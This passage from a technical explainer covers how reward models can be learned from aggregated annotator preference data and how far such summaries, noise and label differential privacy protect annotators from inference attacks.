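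The first integral measures how much of the vote y1 keeps as the penalty grows, and the second measures how much y2 keeps as the bonus for y1 grows. In the offensive-response example, y1 would still win 10% of the votes with a penalty of 5, which would reveal the minority's strong feelings. The formula works for any distribution of rewards, but the bonuses and penalties must be large enough to change nearly everyone's mind. They must also be worth the same to everyone, which is doubtful if the developer pays them in money.

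### The cheapest addition for each summary

Some of these additions require new data, but the publisher probably already has others, such as vote counts, panel sizes and anonymous annotator codes. Releasing these would take almost no effort, though it might put the annotators' privacy at risk.

| Published summary | What it identifies | Cheapest useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of random sets of responses | Every response's reward, including the overall level | None, if there are enough sets |
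| Mean score per prompt, with one response from each system | Reward differences between responses from the same system | The mean score of each system |
| Order of responses or of sets | Reward differences, measured in units of noise | Two quality thresholds for some responses, to fix the level and unit |
| Vote share | How many people prefer each response, and the reward gap if everyone shares one reward function | Annotator codes, to measure persistent disagreement, or response times, to estimate the average reward |
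| Majority label | Which response most people prefer, and the reward gap if everyone shares one reward function and the developer knows the panel size | Vote counts |
| Consensus ranking | The majority's choice on each pair, unless the majorities form a cycle | Vote counts for each pair |
| Mean rating from a panel | The average reward, if everyone uses the scale in the same way | Annotator codes, to correct for leniency, or panel composition, to estimate the mean of each type |

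## Does withholding individual judgements protect the annotators?

Withholding individual judgements only partly protects annotators. An observer can often work out a person's exact rating from overlapping averages, or from one average and a little outside knowledge. A publisher can limit this by adding random noise to each average. Developers can still recover the rewards from noisy averages, but they need more data.

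### Working out a rating from averages

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each rate one response from 0 to 4, and a publisher releases the average for each pair of annotators:

{Ana, Ben}: 3
{Ben, Chloe}: 1.5
{Ana, Chloe}: 2.5

The arithmetic that recovered the rewards of three responses from pair means also gives Ana's rating as 3 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 4, Ben's as 2 and Chloe's as 1. It works exactly when the same matrix condition holds. The observer's task is easier than the developer's because one set of exact averages is enough to recover the ratings themselves, whereas the developer wants the reward behind many noisy ratings.

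Updating a dataset can also expose a rating. Say four people give a response a mean rating of 3, and the mean falls to 2.6 when Dan joins the panel. Dan's rating must be 5 × 2.6 − 4 × 3 = 1. Rounding both means to one decimal place would not hide it, because the result would be off by at most 0.45 and would still round to 1. To work this out, someone would need to know the panel's size, which OpenAssistant publishes beside each value, and that Dan was the new member, which a colleague might know.

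A single average can reveal individual ratings. A mean of 4 on this scale shows that everyone gave a 4, and in a panel of two, each annotator can use their own rating to work out the other's. Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, point out that unanimous sets are especially common when one answer is rare. If 5% of labels are "yes", about 66% of random sets of eight contain no "yes", and publishing a "yes" share of zero for such a set reveals all eight labels.

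Their formulas also show the risk to a typical person. If half of all labels are "yes" and the observer has no other way to predict them, knowing the share of yeses in a set of four raises the chance of correctly guessing a member's label from 50% to 69%. For sets of 100, it rises only to 54%.

Javanmard and colleagues note that non-overlapping sets of at least K items satisfy *k-anonymity*, which means that nobody can distinguish a response's label from those of at least K − 1 others. This guarantee is weak because if all eight people in a set are known to have given the same answer, everyone knows how each of them answered.

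Models trained on summaries can also leak information. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a language model on each region's average answers to the World Values Survey. An attacker with access to the model's parameters could often tell which region a record came from, which exposed the region's opinions but no individual's.

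### Label differential privacy

*Label differential privacy* limits what an observer can learn about any one label, here a rating or a choice. It treats the prompts and responses as public. A publishing procedure M satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one label, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

In other words, whatever the publisher releases would have been almost as likely if one annotator had answered differently. An observer's odds on any label can change by a factor of at most e^ε, even if the observer knows every other label. An observer who starts out thinking two ratings are equally likely can become at most 52% sure of one when ε is 0.1, 73% sure when it is 1, and over 99% sure when it is 5. Many methods use a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side.

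An exact average cannot satisfy this condition for any ε. If one rating in a set of four falls from 4 to 3, the mean might fall from 3 to 2.75. The probability of publishing a 3 then drops from 1 to 0, and no multiple of 0 is as large as 1. *Label Differential Privacy via Aggregation* (Brahmbhatt, Saket and colleagues, 2023) shows that forming the sets at random doesn't help. If every rating belongs to exactly one set, the published means determine the total of all ratings, however the publisher formed the sets, and changing one rating changes that total.

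Brahmbhatt and colleagues also find a form of aggregation that does give a guarantee without added noise:

1. Draw a random weight for each record from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Multiply the record's features and its label by that weight.
3. Add up the weighted features and the weighted labels, and publish the two totals but not the weights.

The publisher repeats this with new weights to produce another aggregate. Given the feature totals, the label total has a normal distribution whose variance is the squared error, summed over all records, of the best linear prediction of the labels from the features. If this error is large, changing one label barely alters the distribution, but if the features predicted the labels perfectly, the feature totals would determine the label total and the labels would have no protection.

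The guarantee allows few aggregates to be released. From 132 million records in the 1940 US census, Brahmbhatt and colleagues could release 247 aggregates with ε = 1 and 24,706 with ε = 10. The method would suit a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, but most reward models need the text of each response. When the individual features are public, the researchers also add noise to a small share of the labels.

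### Adding noise to averages

A more direct method is to add noise to the mean itself. On a scale from 0 to 4, changing one rating moves the mean of K ratings by at most 4/K. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak, gives ε-label differential privacy if its scale is

4 / (K · ε)

and the sets do not overlap. For a panel of five and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.13. If the annotators did not trust the publisher and each added noise to their own rating, the noise in the panel's mean would have a standard deviation of 2.53.

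Noise also stops the attack on Dan. With ε = 1 for each of the two means, the observer's estimate of Dan's rating has a standard deviation of 8, twice the length of the scale. The original four annotators are less protected than Dan because their ratings went into both means. Privacy losses add up when several releases use the same label, so each of the four has a total budget of ε = 2.

The rewards remain identifiable because the noise averages zero, which leaves the expected means unchanged. This holds only if the publisher does not trim noisy means to fit the rating scale. If the true mean is 4 and the noise has a scale of 1, reducing every value above 4 to 4 lowers the average published value to about 3.5, so the developer would underestimate the best responses.

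Javanmard and colleagues studied which set size works best with such noise in *Learning from Aggregate responses*. They clip extreme labels, average them over each set and add Laplace noise. Among sizes from one to five, sets of one were best with the set-level loss and sets of five with the instance-level loss, and the latter combination had the lowest error overall. (Their noise is half as large as it should be, because a label can move from one end of the clipped range to the other. The algorithm as written therefore guarantees 2ε, but this does not affect the best set size.)

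The advantage of sets of five comes from shrinkage. In their analysis, the clipped range slowly widens as the dataset grows, until privacy noise outweighs every other source of error, including the bias from shrinkage. The squared error with the instance-level loss is then proportional to 1/K². Correcting for the shrinkage multiplies this error by K², so the corrected error doesn't depend on set size.

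Extending the earlier Fisher-information calculation gives a similar result. The table shows how many ratings give a developer as much information about differences in reward as one exact individual rating. The calculation assumes a scale from 0 to 4, rating errors with a standard deviation of 1, and training with squared error.

| Published data | No privacy noise | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
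| Individual ratings | 1 | 4.6 | 33 |
| Means of four random responses | 4 | 7.6 | 36 |
| Means of four similar responses | 1 | 1.9 | 9 |

With ε = 1, averaging random responses in fours adds only 9% to the number of ratings needed, because larger sets need less noise, which nearly makes up for having fewer labels. Averaging similar responses is much better than publishing individual ratings with noise. Javanmard and colleagues found similar results in experiments with PriorBoost, the algorithm that sorts responses before forming sets. Larger sets improved its predictions at any given ε but worsened predictions from random sets. With sets of 64 and ε of at least 0.3, PriorBoost predicted almost as well as it did without noise.

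Noise also makes sorting safer, because the guarantee holds however similar the ratings in a set are. But it makes overlapping sets a poor choice. If each rating appears in four sets of four, the publisher has to divide the privacy budget among them, which makes the noise in each mean four times as large. At ε = 1, the developer then gets four times as many means but little more than a quarter of the information that non-overlapping sets would provide.

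### Protecting choices and reward models

Annotators can also protect their own choices before anyone else sees them. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, use *randomised response*, which reverses each choice with probability

1 / (1 + e^ε)

or 27% when ε is 1. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would underestimate the reward gaps because reversals bring the vote shares closer to 50%. To correct this, the researchers use the loss

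−(1 − q) · log p + q · log(1 − p)

where q is the reversal probability and p is the model's probability for the reported choice. Averaged over the random reversals, this loss equals the ordinary one multiplied by 1 − 2q, so it has the same minimum. The developer has to know q, whereas fitting noisy means does not require knowing the size of the noise.

For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that randomised response multiplies the bound on estimation error by

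(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

This factor is 2.2 for ε = 1 and 20 for ε = 0.1. Since the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of choices, a developer would need about 4.7 times as many choices in the first case and 400 times as many in the second to restore the original bound.

Choices still compare well with noisy ratings. At ε = 1 and under the table's assumptions, annotators comparing two nearly equal responses would have to read about 15 responses to provide as much information as one exact rating. With means of four random responses, they would have to read 36.

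If annotators trust the developer with their real choices, the developer can add noise once, during training. The extra error then shrinks in proportion to 1/(εn), where n is the number of choices, and soon becomes small compared with the ordinary error, which is of order 1/√n. In Chowdhury and colleagues' simulations, training without privacy did best and randomised response did worst, as expected, but the simulations used only synthetic data with at most ten features.

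For a majority label, the publisher can pick the winner at random, with odds that favour the response with more votes. Qi and colleagues describe this method, called the *exponential mechanism*, for survey answers. With two responses, it chooses each with probability proportional to e^(ε · votes/2). When a panel of five votes four to one and ε is 1, it publishes the true majority 82% of the time. When a panel of 1,000 splits 520 to 480, it does so almost every time. As with ordinary majority labels, a developer who knows the panel size can recover the reward gap if all annotators share one reward function, but here the developer must also know ε.

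In their experiments, however, Qi and colleagues got the lowest error at most budgets by computing a summary answer and then applying randomised response to it. The stated values of ε probably understate the privacy loss. The researchers reworded each survey question 20 times, and their description implies that they randomised each version's label separately. Anyone who saw all 20 labels could take the most common one, and the total budget for the question would be 20ε.

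Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect the whole record, including the prompt, because users may reveal medical or other personal details in it. When training the reward model, they limit how much any record can affect each step and add noise to the step. Only this training uses up the privacy budget, because choosing among responses with the finished model doesn't use the original data. The same principle applies to data synthesis. According to *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), developers can reuse privately generated preference data with any training method without further privacy loss.

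In theory, Cho and Sun's method falls short of the best policy by an amount of order d/n without privacy, where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs. Privacy adds a term of order d/(n²ε²). With 32,000 pairs and ε = 0.5, the added term is 1/8,000 of the first, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Cho and Sun tested the method on 32,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, training only a final linear layer on top of a 2-billion-parameter language model.

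| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model and private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The percentages show how often each method scored the preferred response higher. The accuracy lost to privacy is unknown without a non-private result for the same reward model. But accuracy rose by less than one percentage point when ε quadrupled, which suggests that the frozen language model limited performance more than the noise did. The comparison with the other two methods is rough, because Cho and Sun scored those by the probability the trained policy gave each response.

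### What a publisher gains

Exact summaries do not show individual ratings directly, and all the earlier consistency results still hold. How well they protect annotators depends on what else an observer knows and what the publisher releases later. Adding noise makes the protection measurable and independent of the observer's knowledge, but it slows learning.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues found no significant advantage for exact averages, even by a measure that does not assume a well-informed attacker. Using yes-or-no labels, they compared exact shares, noisy shares and randomised response. They measured how much each release improved an attacker's guesses and how well a model trained on it could predict labels. On average, the three offered similar trade-offs between privacy and accuracy. Randomised response did best when the researchers looked at the largest changes in an attacker's odds,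 and its margin over exact shares was wider on advertising clicks, where nearly all labels are "no".

Label differential privacy protects one label at a time, but annotators usually supply many. HelpSteer2's figures imply an average of at least 60 ratings per person. With a privacy budget of 1 for each rating, simple addition gives a total of 60, which guarantees almost nothing. More careful accounting lowers the total, but a publisher who wants to protect people rather than single ratings still needs far more noise or fewer ratings from each annotator. Releasing annotator codes would help developers correct for leniency, but it also makes it easier for an observer to combine everything one person has revealed.
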